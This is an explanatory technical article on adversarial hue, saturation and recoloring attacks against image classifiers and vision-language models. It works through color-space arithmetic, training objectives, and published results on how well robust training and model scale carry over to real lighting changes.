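# Adversarial color, hue and lighting changes in robust training, and whether they prepare classifiers for real light and cameras

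## What is an adversarial color change, and how does it differ from a change of light?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial color change is a change to the photograph's colors that a search algorithm has chosen because it makes the classifier give a wrong answer, although a person would still give the picture the same label. The change might rotate every hue by some angle, brighten the whole image, or replace each color with another. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which finds the most damaging changes while the model is still learning and trains it on them.

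Colors also change without an attack. Evening sunlight is redder than noon sunlight, and cameras sometimes estimate a lamp's color incorrectly. A classifier trained to withstand the worst recoloring within some limits may also handle these changes. Whether it does depends on which recolorings the search during training could produce, and on how changes in light alter the pixel values.

### Threat models and the training objective

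A threat model is the set of changes to an input that an attacker may make. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) writes it as a function $t$, where $t(\{x\})$ is the set of altered versions of an image $x$ that the attacker may submit. The attack succeeds if any image in that set gets a wrong label. The most common threat model, called a pixel-norm attack, lets the attacker change each pixel value separately by up to a small limit such as 8/255 (image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255). A functional threat model instead applies one function $f$ to every pixel, turning $(x_1,\ldots,x_n)$ into $(f(x_1),\ldots,f(x_n))$, so two pixels of equal color stay equal. A color family, such as all hue shifts up to 30 degrees, is usually a functional threat model with only a few adjustable numbers.

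Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and training into a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label, drawn together from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of images the model should handle. The model's weights are $\theta$, and the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. The threat model is $\mathcal{S}$, and $\delta$ is one change from it. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change that raises the loss most on this image. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over images, and the outer minimum is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ to make that average small.

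Most color changes don't simply add a perturbation to the image, so it is cleaner to write $T_\varphi(x)$ for the image after a change with settings $\varphi$, and to maximize $L(\theta, T_\varphi(x), y)$ over the allowed $\varphi$. For hue shifts of up to 30 degrees, $\varphi$ is a single angle between −30 and +30 degrees.

Training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, it first runs the inner search, usually projected gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how the loss responds to each number the attacker controls, steps in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the result back inside the limits. Then it takes one ordinary training step on the altered images. The search might in principle miss the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered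 tightly, with no outliers. This suggests that the search is reliable for pixel-norm attacks, but it doesn't prove it, and the experiment didn't test color families. With a single hue angle, the search is much less likely to miss the worst case, because one can try every degree.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images. Robust accuracy is accuracy on those images after an attack has searched for the worst allowed change to each one, so a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is.

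Random augmentation takes less computation than searching for the worst $\varphi$. It draws $\varphi$ at random from the family and trains on the result, which replaces the inner maximum with an average. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a model misclassifies each test image at exactly one of the 61 whole-degree shifts from −30 to +30. Under random shifts it scores 60/61, or about 98%, but its robust accuracy is zero because every image has a shift that makes the model fail.

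### One pixel in several color spaces

An orange-brown pixel can have red, green and blue (RGB) values of 204, 102 and 51, which become 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 when divided by 255.

HSV describes the same pixel by hue, saturation and value. *Color conversions*, a documentation page for the image-processing library OpenCV, gives the formulas. Value is the largest of the three numbers, so $V=0.8$. Saturation is the difference between the largest and smallest numbers, divided by the value, or $(0.8-0.2)/0.8=0.75$. When red is the largest channel, hue is $60\times(G-B)/(V-\min)$. Here that is $60\times 0.2/0.6=20$ degrees, a third of the way from red (0) to yellow (60).

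HSV is easy to compute but matches human vision poorly. Pure blue and pure yellow both have $V=1$, but blue looks far darker. CIELAB, from 1976, was meant to match human vision better. It has a lightness axis $L$ from 0 to 100, an $a$ axis from green to red and a $b$ axis from blue to yellow, and distances between colors roughly match the differences people see. W3C's *CSS Color Module Level 4* (2022), a draft standard for web colors, puts pure blue at a lightness of about 30 and pure yellow at about 98.

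Converting an image to CIELAB takes one extra step because the stored pixel values are not proportional to light. Image files use a nonlinear code that gives more of its 256 levels to dark tones, where the eye is more sensitive. *A Standard Default Color Space for the Internet* (Stokes, Anderson and colleagues, 1996) proposed sRGB, the format that most image files now follow. Its code has an effective gamma of 2.2, so light is roughly proportional to the stored value raised to the power 2.2. The paper gives the example of a mid-level gray, which would be stored as only 46 out of 255 if files recorded light directly.

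Raising 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 to the power 2.2 gives linear values of 0.612, 0.133 and 0.029. Three weighted sums turn these into the standard quantities $X=0.305$, $Y=0.228$ and $Z=0.055$, of which $Y$ measures how bright the color is to the eye. Dividing each by its value for white (0.950, 1 and 1.089) and taking cube roots yields 0.6849, 0.6105 and 0.3702. Then

$$L=116\times0.6105-16\approx 55,\quad a=500\times(0.6849-0.6105)\approx 37,\quad b=200\times(0.6105-0.3702)\approx 48.$$

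CIELUV, a related color space, uses the same $L$ as CIELAB but computes the two color axes from ratios of $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. In CIELUV, the pixel with stored values 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 becomes about (55, 83, 42). The formulas on OpenCV's page omit the conversion from stored to linear values, so putting the stored values straight into them gives a lightness of 74 instead of 55.

What counts as a small color change depends on the color space. Laidlaw and Feizi ran their recoloring attack with limits in RGB and again in CIELUV. In one example from their paper, the RGB version left bright green blotches while the CIELUV version looked natural. They also found HSV awkward for gradient search because its formulas switch abruptly depending on which channel is largest. CIELAB has known faults too. W3C notes that it overstates differences between very saturated colors, and that a strong blue turns visibly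 purple as one reduces its colorfulness at a supposedly constant hue. Hue angles also differ between spaces. Pure green sits at 120 degrees in HSV and at about 134 in CIELAB, so a description of a 30-degree hue shift needs to name the space.

### From light to stored pixel

The color of a surface in a photograph starts with two physical quantities. As W3C defines it, an object's color depends on how much light it reflects at each wavelength and on how much light of that wavelength falls on it. The camera adds a third, the sensitivity of its red, green and blue sensors. For channel $c$ the raw reading is

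$$p_c=\sum_{\lambda} E(\lambda)\,R(\lambda)\,S_c(\lambda),$$

where $\lambda$ runs over wavelengths, $E$ is the illuminant (the light on the scene), $R$ is the surface's reflectance and $S_c$ is the sensor's sensitivity.

The camera then processes the reading. Afifi and Brown, in *Supplementary Materials for What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, describe white balance as a multiplication of each channel by its own gain $w_c$, which the camera picks to cancel the color of the illuminant. Near the end comes a tone curve $T$, the nonlinear map to stored values. Leaving aside the other steps of a real camera, the stored pixel is

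$$I_c=T(w_c\,p_c).$$

A change of light enters at the start of this chain, wavelength by wavelength, whereas an adversarial color change acts on $I_c$, at the end. Some changes of light have a simple equivalent in $I_c$. Suppose the light doubles at every wavelength the blue sensor picks up, and no other sensor picks up those wavelengths. Then $p_{blue}$ doubles. If the camera halves its blue gain, the photograph does not change; otherwise it takes on a blue cast. In the uncorrected case, a tone curve that is a pure power of 1/2.2 multiplies the stored blue value by $2^{1/2.2}\approx1.37$ in every pixel, up to the maximum the file can hold. Real tone curves are not pure powers, and Afifi and Brown warn that a single gamma cannot properly undo the processing of an arbitrary camera. The constant factor of 1.37 is therefore an idealization, but it is useful for comparing changes of light with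 the usual color attacks.

### Four changes to the same pixel

The table shows how four changes affect the orange pixel and a mid-gray one. The changes are large to keep the arithmetic easy to check.

| Change | Orange pixel (R, G, B) | Its hue, saturation, value | Gray pixel (R, G, B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.80, 0.40, 0.20 | 20°, 0.75, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Rotate hue by 30° | 0.80, 0.70, 0.20 | 50°, 0.75, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
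| Add 0.1 to each stored value | 0.90, 0.50, 0.30 | 20°, 0.67, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 |
| Double the blue light (gain of 1.37 on stored blue) | 0.80, 0.40, 0.27 | 14°, 0.66, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.69 |
| Square each stored value (gamma of 2) | 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 | 12°, 0.94, 0.64 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

The hue rotation turns the orange pixel mustard yellow by changing only its green channel. Its HSV value stays at 0.80, but its CIELAB lightness rises from 55 to about 73, so changing only the hue in HSV also makes the pixel look much brighter.

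Adding brightness keeps the hue but washes the color out. It is also a poor model of a stronger lamp, because more light multiplies the linear values and leaves a black pixel black, while adding 0.1 turns it dark gray. The gamma change darkens the pixel, makes it more saturated, and unintentionally shifts its hue by 8 degrees.

As the gray column shows, a hue rotation does not change a gray pixel, because gray has no hue to rotate. Brightness and gamma changes turn it into a different gray, and only the channel gain gives it a color. A uniform change in the color of the light tints everything, including white walls and gray roads, so no hue rotation can reproduce it.

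### Three ways to test a trained model

The obvious way to test a model trained against a family of color changes is to search that family again on new images, within the same limits, and report robust accuracy. A harder test uses attacks from other threat models, such as pixel-norm attacks or small spatial distortions. A third test uses changes that were not chosen to fool the model. These include photometric corruptions (benchmark distortions of brightness, contrast or saturation at fixed strengths), photographs from cameras with the wrong white balance, and scenes under real lamps and weather.

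Laidlaw and Feizi report the first two kinds of test side by side. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, applying their own recoloring attack, ReColorAdv, to half of each batch. They compared it with a network that had no adversarial training.

| Test | No adversarial training | Trained on ReColorAdv |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images | 92.2% | 88.7% |
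| ReColorAdv (CIELUV) | 3.0% | 45.8% |
| Pixel-norm attack, 8/255 | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Spatial distortion | 0.9% | 3.6% |

Nearly all the gain stays with the attack used in training. In the same experiment, however, a network trained on the pixel-norm attack kept 50.6% accuracy under ReColorAdv, more than the network trained on ReColorAdv itself. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that robustness carries over between these two attacks because both change pixel values in place, while spatial distortion moves content around. Gains can therefore carry over to another threat model, more in one direction than the other, and one has to measure how much.

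Afifi and Brown give a first indication of how models handle color changes that no attacker chose, though they used random augmentation rather than adversarial training. The models they trained on random RGB or HSV jitter did best on test images jittered in the same way. On images with white-balance casts, a model trained on imitations of such casts did better than the jitter-trained models.

Mądry and colleagues point out that a small worst-case loss guarantees that no allowed change fools the model. The objective has no term for changes outside $\mathcal{S}$, so success within the family guarantees little outside it. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same point about training on adversarial examples in general, which does not guarantee protection against new kinds of attack.

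Hue rotation is an extreme case because it leaves saturation and value unchanged at any angle. A classifier that ignores hue and uses only the other two channels is therefore perfectly robust to every rotation, and its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy. But the other three changes in the table each alter saturation, value or both, which the training has not prepared the classifier for. The training objective does not discourage ignoring hue in this way, but whether real networks learn to do so is an empirical question.

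### What a family can express and how far its limits reach

A real change can fall outside the training set $\mathcal{S}$ for two quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

One possibility is that the family cannot express the change. Hue rotation cannot produce the bluer light, because no angle tints a gray pixel. Widening the limit from 30 degrees to 180 would not help, so the family needs another parameter. Functional threat models are far more flexible, but they must keep equal colors equal. If a shadow falls across half of a white wall, pixels that had the same stored color now differ, and no single function $f$ can do that to the original image.

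Even without a shadow, two uniformly lit surfaces can look identical under one lamp and different under another, because they reflect different mixtures of wavelengths. Suppose the red sensor responds equally to two wavelengths. Surface A reflects 0.5 of each, and surface B reflects 0.9 of the first and 0.1 of the second. Under a light with one unit of each wavelength, both give a reading of 1.0. If the light has only half a unit of the second wavelength, A reads 0.75 and B reads 0.95. The surfaces matched in the first photograph but differ in the second, so again no recoloring of the first gives the second.

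The other reason is that the family can express the change, but its limits are too tight to allow it in full. A functional threat model can express "multiply stored blue by 1.37", but in their RGB experiments Laidlaw and Feizi let each channel of a color change by at most 0.1. The bluer light raises the orange pixel's blue value by 0.07, which is within the limit, but it raises the gray pixel's by 0.19, which is not. The same cap would limit a hue rotation of the orange pixel to 10 degrees. Here wider limits do help, but they also allow many more recolorings that no lamp could produce, and the model has to withstand those too. Such limits are meant to keep the altered image looking close to the original, and a real change of light can exceed them.

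Pixel-norm attacks are an extreme case of the same problem. They can change each pixel independently, so with a large enough limit they can turn any image into any other, including one with different shadows or color casts. At a limit of 8/255, or about 0.03, they can produce only the faintest of these changes.

Even when a real change lies inside the family and its limits, the guarantee may be of little use. Robust accuracy is then a lower bound on the model's accuracy under the real change, provided both are measured on the same images and the search found the worst allowed change. For the network trained on ReColorAdv, that bound is 45.8%. An ordinary network with 92.2% accuracy on clean images could easily stay above 45.8% in mildly blue light, and the bound would then be no reason to prefer the trained network. It is more useful to compare the two networks under the real light.

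## How easily does shifting hue and saturation fool a classifier, and does training on shifts repair it?

An attacker can rotate an image's hue without gradients or knowledge of the model's weights, so almost anyone could carry out the attack. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) changed hue and saturation together and found that this makes an ordinary classifier fail almost completely. They use "semantic" to mean that a person still sees the same object in the image, however much the pixel values change. They expected this to hold for recolored images because of the shape bias, a finding from psychology that people name objects by shape more than by color.

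### The attack step by step

The attacker wants an image that people label as before but the classifier labels differently. No formula captures what people see, so Hosseini and Poovendran replaced that condition with a simple rule in HSV: the value channel must stay fixed. They treat value as the channel that holds the object's structure. Changing hue and saturation separately in every pixel would obey the rule but leave visible noise, so they shift all pixels by the same two numbers, $\delta_H$ and $\delta_S$:

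$$x_H^*=(x_H+\delta_H)\bmod 1,\qquad x_S^*=\mathrm{clip}(x_S+\delta_S,\,0,\,1),\qquad x_V^*=x_V.$$

Hue here runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 360 degrees. Both ends of the scale are red, so a hue that passes 1 wraps around to 0, and 0.9 plus 0.3 gives 0.2. Saturation runs from 0 (gray) to 1 (full color) and is clipped to that range. For the orange pixel with stored values 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20, a hue shift of 0.25 moves the hue from 20 to 110 degrees, and a saturation shift of −0.25 lowers the saturation from 0.75 to 0.50. The result is a pale green of about 0.47, 0.80 and 0.40.

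Large saturation shifts look unnatural, so the stated goal is to fool the classifier with the smallest possible $|\delta_S|$. The algorithm only approximates this, making up to 1,000 random trials, numbered $i=0$ to 999, and stopping at the first one that changes the label. Each trial draws the hue shift from the whole wheel and the saturation shift from between $-i/1000$ and $+i/1000$. The first trial changes only hue, trials around number 500 allow saturation shifts of up to half the scale, and the last ones allow almost any shift. Images that are easy to misclassify therefore get only mild saturation changes, while those that are harder to misclassify are eventually tested in versions that are nearly gray or garishly bright.

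### What happened on CIFAR-10

Hosseini and Poovendran ran the attack on three networks. The first was VGG16, a standard image classifier, with no special training. The second was the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against pixel-norm attacks. The third was a VGG16 trained in every epoch on both the original images and randomly color-shifted copies.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after up to 1,000 trials |
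| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16, ordinary training | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Network trained on pixel-norm attacks | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 trained on random shifts | 89.9% | 69.1% |

(The paper's introduction gives 8.6% for the second network, a difference too small to matter.)

The attacker can also often choose which wrong label the classifier gives. When Hosseini and Poovendran searched for a particular wrong label on VGG16, they succeeded 35.4% of the time. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong labels, so shifting hue and saturation can make VGG16 give an average image about three of them.

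Pixel-norm training gave almost no protection here, although Laidlaw and Feizi's pixel-norm-trained network kept 50.6% accuracy under their recoloring attack, probably because their recolorings stayed close to the original. A hue rotation of only 30 degrees changes the green value of the orange pixel by 0.30, about ten times the usual pixel-norm limit of 8/255. Training on small changes to each pixel seems to help with small recolorings but not with large ones.

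Training on shifts helped much more. It raised accuracy under attack from 5.7% to 69.1%, at a cost of 3.7 points of clean accuracy. This was random augmentation, with hue shifts from the whole wheel and saturation shifts between −1 and 1. (Attacks that follow gradients over hue along with other controls came later.)

The repair is incomplete. The retrained network loses about 21 points under this attack, while a classifier that used only the value channel would lose none, so the network still relies on color for many images. A finer search could lower the 69.1% accuracy but not raise it.

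The test also used the same kind of shifts as the training. Hosseini and Poovendran warn that the network probably remains vulnerable to other changes that preserve meaning, but they did not test any. Their experiment is good evidence that a network can learn to withstand most hue and saturation shifts, but it doesn't show whether that robustness carries over to other changes.

### A thousand chances against one

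The attack's first trial, a single random hue shift with no change in saturation, succeeded on just over 14% of images. VGG16 therefore kept an accuracy of roughly 80 to 86% on that trial, depending on whether the 14% includes images it already got wrong, so the fall to 5.7% does not mean that almost any recoloring defeats the model.

The two numbers differ so much because the search needs to succeed only once per image. Suppose a fraction $p$ of all shifts fools the model on some image, and ignore the widening of the saturation range. The model then classifies the image correctly in all 1,000 independent trials with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$. If $p$ is 1%, the model is right on a single random shift 99% of the time, but its chance of being right on all 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. Even if $p$ is 0.1%, that chance is only 37%.

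The 5.7% figure applies when an attacker can keep recoloring an image until the classifier gets it wrong. Accidental color changes, such as those from a camera, aren't selected as the worst of a thousand attempts, so the single-shift figure is a better estimate for them, provided that they resemble hue rotations.

### Recolorings that no lamp could produce

Hue shifts mostly don't match changes in real lighting. In a photograph of an orange pumpkin against a blue sky, the stored red, green and blue values might be 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20 for the pumpkin and 0.20, 0.60 and 0.80 for the sky. These colors are 180 degrees apart in hue, so a half turn swaps them exactly. The pumpkin's blue value quadruples and the sky's falls to a quarter. With a tone curve exponent of 1/2.2, a fourfold change in stored value is about a 21-fold change in light. To produce the same shift, a new lamp would have to supply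 about 21 times as much blue light to the pumpkin and a twenty-first as much to the sky, while leaving a gray fence between them unchanged.

A real lamp scales the blue light by roughly the same factor across the whole scene. Only a very contrived set of surfaces and lamps could swap orange and blue while leaving gray unchanged.

Shifting saturation can turn grays that look identical into visibly different colors. Grays with RGB values of (0.51, 0.50, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.50, 0.51) have hues of 0 and 240 degrees. Adding 0.3 to the saturation of both produces a dull red (0.51, 0.35, 0.35) and a dull blue (0.35, 0.35, 0.51). A faint unevenness in a white wall can therefore become colored patches, whereas colored light would tint the wall roughly evenly.

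A large hue shift is better understood as repainting the objects than as changing the light. A blue pumpkin is unusual but possible, and most people would still call it a pumpkin. Where hue determines the class, as with ripe and unripe fruit, the correct label may change too. The attack therefore measures how much a classifier relies on the usual colors of things. Resisting it requires far more tolerance to color changes than coping with a different lamp does.

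### Do bigger models and more data help?

VGG16 and CIFAR-10 are old and small by current standards. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 pretrained models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used validation images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and made one random change to each image's hue, saturation, contrast or brightness. Hue could shift to any point on the color wheel, saturation and contrast varied by factors of 0.1 to 1.9, and the brightness setting ranged from 0.3 to 1.7.

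The failure rates below include only images that the model classified correctly before the change. CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with captions, while DINOv2 and ViT-MAE learned from unlabeled images.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Training images (millions) | Hue | Saturation | Contrast | Brightness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-MAE | 112 | 1.2 | 33.6% | 8.3% | 13.7% | 30.0% |
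| CLIP ViT-B-32 (OpenAI data) | 151 | 400 | 27.5% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 20.8% |
| SigLIP-B | 203 | 22,000 | 15.3% | 3.8% | 6.5% | 16.1% |
| ResNet50 | 26 | 1.2 | 14.6% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 10.0% |
| CLIP ViT-H-14 | 986 | 5,000 | 8.7% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 8.7% |
| DINOv2-S | 23 | 142 | 7.0% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 8.7% |
| DINOv2-G | 1,140 | 142 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 3.8% |

Hue was the most damaging of the four changes for 27 of the 36 models. ResNet50, a common older network, failed on 14.6% of images, close to VGG16's result for one random hue shift on CIFAR-10. The best model failed on 2.1%, so not every model is this vulnerable.

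Averaged over the six attack categories that Zimmerli and colleagues tested, model size predicts failure rates better than the amount of training data does. Failure rates fall by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size and by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in data. Bigger models tend to have more data, and when both are fitted together, the drops are 12.5 points for size and only 0.5 for data. These slopes may not hold for hue, because color is just one of the six categories, which also include translucent geometric masks, swapped backgrounds and artistic renditions.

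Larger training sets and larger models don't seem to make classifiers much better at ignoring hue shifts. Across the 36 models, the hue failure rate has a correlation of −0.04 with the logarithm of training-set size and −0.22 with the logarithm of model size. Its correlation with clean ImageNet accuracy is stronger, at −0.86, or −0.65 without the four least accurate models. (These correlations are calculated from the paper's tables and do not appear in the paper.) Models that are more accurate on ImageNet also tend to be better at ignoring a hue shift, even on images they classified correctly before the shift.

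Comparisons within a model family are more reliable because fewer other things differ. The four DINOv2 models share the same 142 million carefully selected images, and their hue failure rate falls from 7.0% to 2.1% as the model grows fiftyfold. More data helps less consistently than a larger model. A CLIP ViT-L-14 network fails on 14.5% of hue shifts after training on 2.5 billion images, but on 10.8% after training on 2 billion selected by a quality filter. For BEiTv2, another pretrained network, adding a labeled set more than ten times larger to its fine-tuning changed the hue failure rate from 7.7% to 7.9%. The tables do not list how much random recoloring each model's training included, which could explain much of the variation.

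These results don't show how the models would do against a search for angles that fool them. DINOv2-G's 2.1% could mean that 2.1% of images fail at every angle, in which case a search would find few other failures. It could also mean that every image fails at 2.1% of angles, in which case a search of 1,000 trials would find a failure for nearly every image.

Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet50 on images overlaid with colored geometric masks. The resulting networks coped with masks of new shapes and sizes but did worse when the masks had new colors. This is another case in which networks were less robust to colors they had not been trained on, though the experiment did not test hue-shifted photographs.

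### Hue shifts and vision-language models

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in words. The test used 493 pictures, with questions whose answers do not depend on color. The researchers rotated hue by 90, 180 or 270 degrees in the whole image, the object the question is about, or the largest unrelated region, which gave nine recolored versions of each picture. A model gets credit for a picture only if it answers correctly on the original and all nine versions.

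OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 46.2% and Google's Gemini 2 Flash scored 70.7%. The best model, the openly available InternVL2.5-78B, scored 86.2%. Larger models generally did better, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between score and total size.

The scoring rule makes these results look worse than they are. A model that answered each version correctly 92.6% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 46% of the time. A wrong answer on the original picture also counts as a failure, so the score reflects general ability as well as robustness. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score to 69.9% on the same pictures, so at least some of its errors came from how it worked out its answers rather than from the color information its image encoder passed on.

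Newer models seem fairly steady under hue shifts. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families on 49 kinds of image change, including hue shifts of 10, 40 and 90 degrees. The paper gives no separate score for hue, but hue never appears in its lists of the five most harmful changes for each model at each strength, so its effect can be no larger than that of the fifth change listed. By that measure, a 10-degree shift lowered none of the nine main models' scores by more than 2.8 points on MMBench, a set of questions about images. For a 90-degree shift the upper limit is looser, ranging from 5.7 points for the largest Qwen model to 12.7 for two of the InternVL models.

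Saxena and colleagues' channel swap offers a better clue. It exchanges the red, green and blue values within each pixel, which changes hue but not HSV value or saturation, because those depend only on the largest and smallest of the three numbers. The swap lowered MMBench scores by 3.2 points on average, the same as removing color altogether. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because they did not screen out questions about color. Mild-looking blur lowered scores more, by about 8 points.

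Hue can still affect how these models represent an image without changing the answer. *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026), which used colored words instead of recolored photographs, reports that changing only the hue of a written word moves its image representation along a scale from negative to positive meaning. The representation is more positive near green and more negative near blue. The effect on answers ranged from large in Qwen2-VL-7B to slight in the LLaVA models.

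## What does an attacker gain from a smooth map from old colors to new ones?

Hosseini and Poovendran's attack has only two settings, one for hue and one for saturation, so it often needs large shifts that leave some images with green skies or purple grass. Laidlaw and Feizi gave the attacker thousands of settings and kept every color change small. Their attack, ReColorAdv, can shift reds one way and pale blues another. It cut an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 3.0%, so fine control over small color changes does about as much damage as rotating hues around the whole wheel. ReColorAdv requires more access than the earlier attack, because it needs the model's weights to compute gradients.

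### A function defined on a grid of colors

In a functional threat model, one function $f$ recolors every pixel. Under Laidlaw and Feizi's restrictions, $f$ may not move any color far and should move similar colors in similar ways.

To turn $f$ into something a computer can search over, they place a grid of points in color space and let the attacker choose where each grid point goes. Interpolation fills in the colors between them. Take a single channel with grid points at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and suppose the attacker moves 0.25 to 0.30 and 0.5 to 0.45. A pixel at 0.40 lies 60% of the way from 0.25 to 0.5, so its new value is

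$$0.4\times0.30+0.6\times0.45=0.39.$$

A pixel at 0.30 lies 20% of the way and moves to 0.33. The gap between the two pixels shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, which lowers the contrast in that range of tones. Tones above 0.75 do not change.

In three dimensions, each color sits in a small box with eight corners, and trilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the corners' new positions. Each corner's weight is the product of three fractions, one for each axis. If a color lies 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 of the way along the box's edges, the far corner gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the eight weights add up to 1. Every color's shift is therefore a weighted average of the corners' shifts, so a limit on how far the grid points can move also applies to every color between them.

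The RGB version of the grid has 25 points along each axis, or 15,625 points in total. Each point has three numbers, which gives the attacker 46,875 settings. A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels, or 3,072 stored values. The rule that equal colors must stay equal therefore restricts the attacker less than it seems, because two pixels whose colors differ by a few grid steps could move almost independently.

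A smoothness penalty limits this freedom. It compares the shifts of neighboring grid points and grows with the difference. In the example above, the point at 0.25 moved by +0.05 and the point at 0.5 by −0.05, which adds 0.10 to the penalty for that pair. If both had moved by +0.05, the pair would have added nothing. The attack looks for the $f$ that minimizes

$$\max\Big(z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i,\;0\Big)+\lambda\sum_{g}\sum_{g'\in\mathcal{N}(g)}\big\|(f(g)-g)-(f(g')-g')\big\|_2 .$$

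Here $z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$ on the recolored image and $y$ is the correct label. The first term is the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong one, and it reaches zero when a wrong label scores as high as the correct one. The paper prints this difference with the opposite sign, which is evidently a mistake, since it would favor correct answers. In the second term, $g$ runs over the grid points and $g'$ over the neighbors of each. The value of $\lambda$ is 0.05.

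The search is projected gradient descent on the grid settings, with 100 steps during training and 300 in testing.

In RGB, the limit is 0.1 per channel, or about 25/255, roughly three times the usual pixel-norm limit. In CIELUV, each axis is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the limit is 0.06, which equals 6 of the 100 units of lightness. The paper gives conflicting values for the two color axes. It describes 0.06 as 3 units, but its rescaling formula maps a span of 200 units to the range from 0 to 1, which would make the limit 12 units.

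The CIELUV grid has 16 points along the lightness axis, compared with 32 along each color axis. Laidlaw and Feizi found that with more lightness points, the attack sometimes gave light and dark shades of the same hue very different colors. For example, it might turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

### Darkening an image and then adding small pixel changes

An attacker can also recolor an image and then change each pixel separately by a small amount. Laidlaw and Feizi prove, for a simple case, that combining the two changes produces images that neither can produce alone.

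The theorem applies to a grayscale image with at least two pixels, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The pixel-norm attack changes each pixel by up to $\epsilon_1$. The functional attack multiplies all pixels by the same factor $c$, between $1-\epsilon_2$ and $1+\epsilon_2$, where $\epsilon_2$ is larger than $\epsilon_1$. At least one pixel must be brighter than $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_2$.

Let $\epsilon_1=0.03$ and $\epsilon_2=0.2$, so that some pixel must be brighter than 0.15. A two-pixel image with values 0.50 and 0.80 meets this condition. Darkening it by 20% gives 0.40 and 0.64, and raising the first pixel by 0.03 then gives 0.43 and 0.64. Pixel changes alone cannot produce this image, because the second pixel has moved by 0.16 and the limit is 0.03. A brightness factor alone cannot produce it either, because the second pixel requires a factor of 0.8, which would put the first at 0.40.

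The general proof follows the same steps. Let $x_2$ be the bright pixel and $x_1$ any other pixel. Suppose the combined attack multiplies the image by $1-\epsilon_2$ and then adds $\epsilon_1$ to $x_1$. The bright pixel moves by $\epsilon_2x_2$, which exceeds $\epsilon_1$ because $x_2>\epsilon_1/\epsilon_2$, so pixel changes alone cannot produce this image. Scaling alone cannot produce it either, because the factor would have to equal $1-\epsilon_2$ to match $x_2$, and that would leave $x_1$ too dark by $\epsilon_1$. The combined attack can also produce every image that either part can produce alone, since it can set the scaling factor $c=1$ or leave the individual pixels unchanged.

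Laidlaw and Feizi state the theorem for sets of starting images, where it can fail. If the set already contains the image with values 0.43 and 0.64, the attacker can reach that image without changing any colors. For a single starting image, the proof is sound.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Allowing an attacker to make more kinds of changes to an image may not produce more images that fool a classifier, so the gain has to be measured. Laidlaw and Feizi started with a ResNet-32, a fairly small network, that had already had ordinary training. They trained a separate copy against each attack and each combination for 50 more passes through the data, leaving half of each batch unaltered. The pixel-norm attack has a limit of 8/255, and the spatial attack, StAdv, moves pixels slightly along a smooth flow. For combinations, the search adjusts the settings of all the attacks together.

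They also tested a network trained with TRADES, a form of pixel-norm training that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on the original and altered images. The networks in the last two rows convert every image to grayscale first. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly, and "recolor" means the CIELUV version unless another color space is named.

| Trained on | Clean | Recolor | Recolor (RGB) | Pixel | Spatial | Recolor + pixel | Recolor + spatial | Spatial + pixel | All three |
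| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 92.2 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recolor | 88.7 | 45.8 | 43.5 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pixel | 84.8 | 50.6 | 74.9 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 8.9 | 11.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Spatial | 82.7 | 8.0 | 16.9 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Recolor + spatial | 89.5 | 23.0 | 31.7 | 0.7 | 10.9 | 0.5 | 8.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
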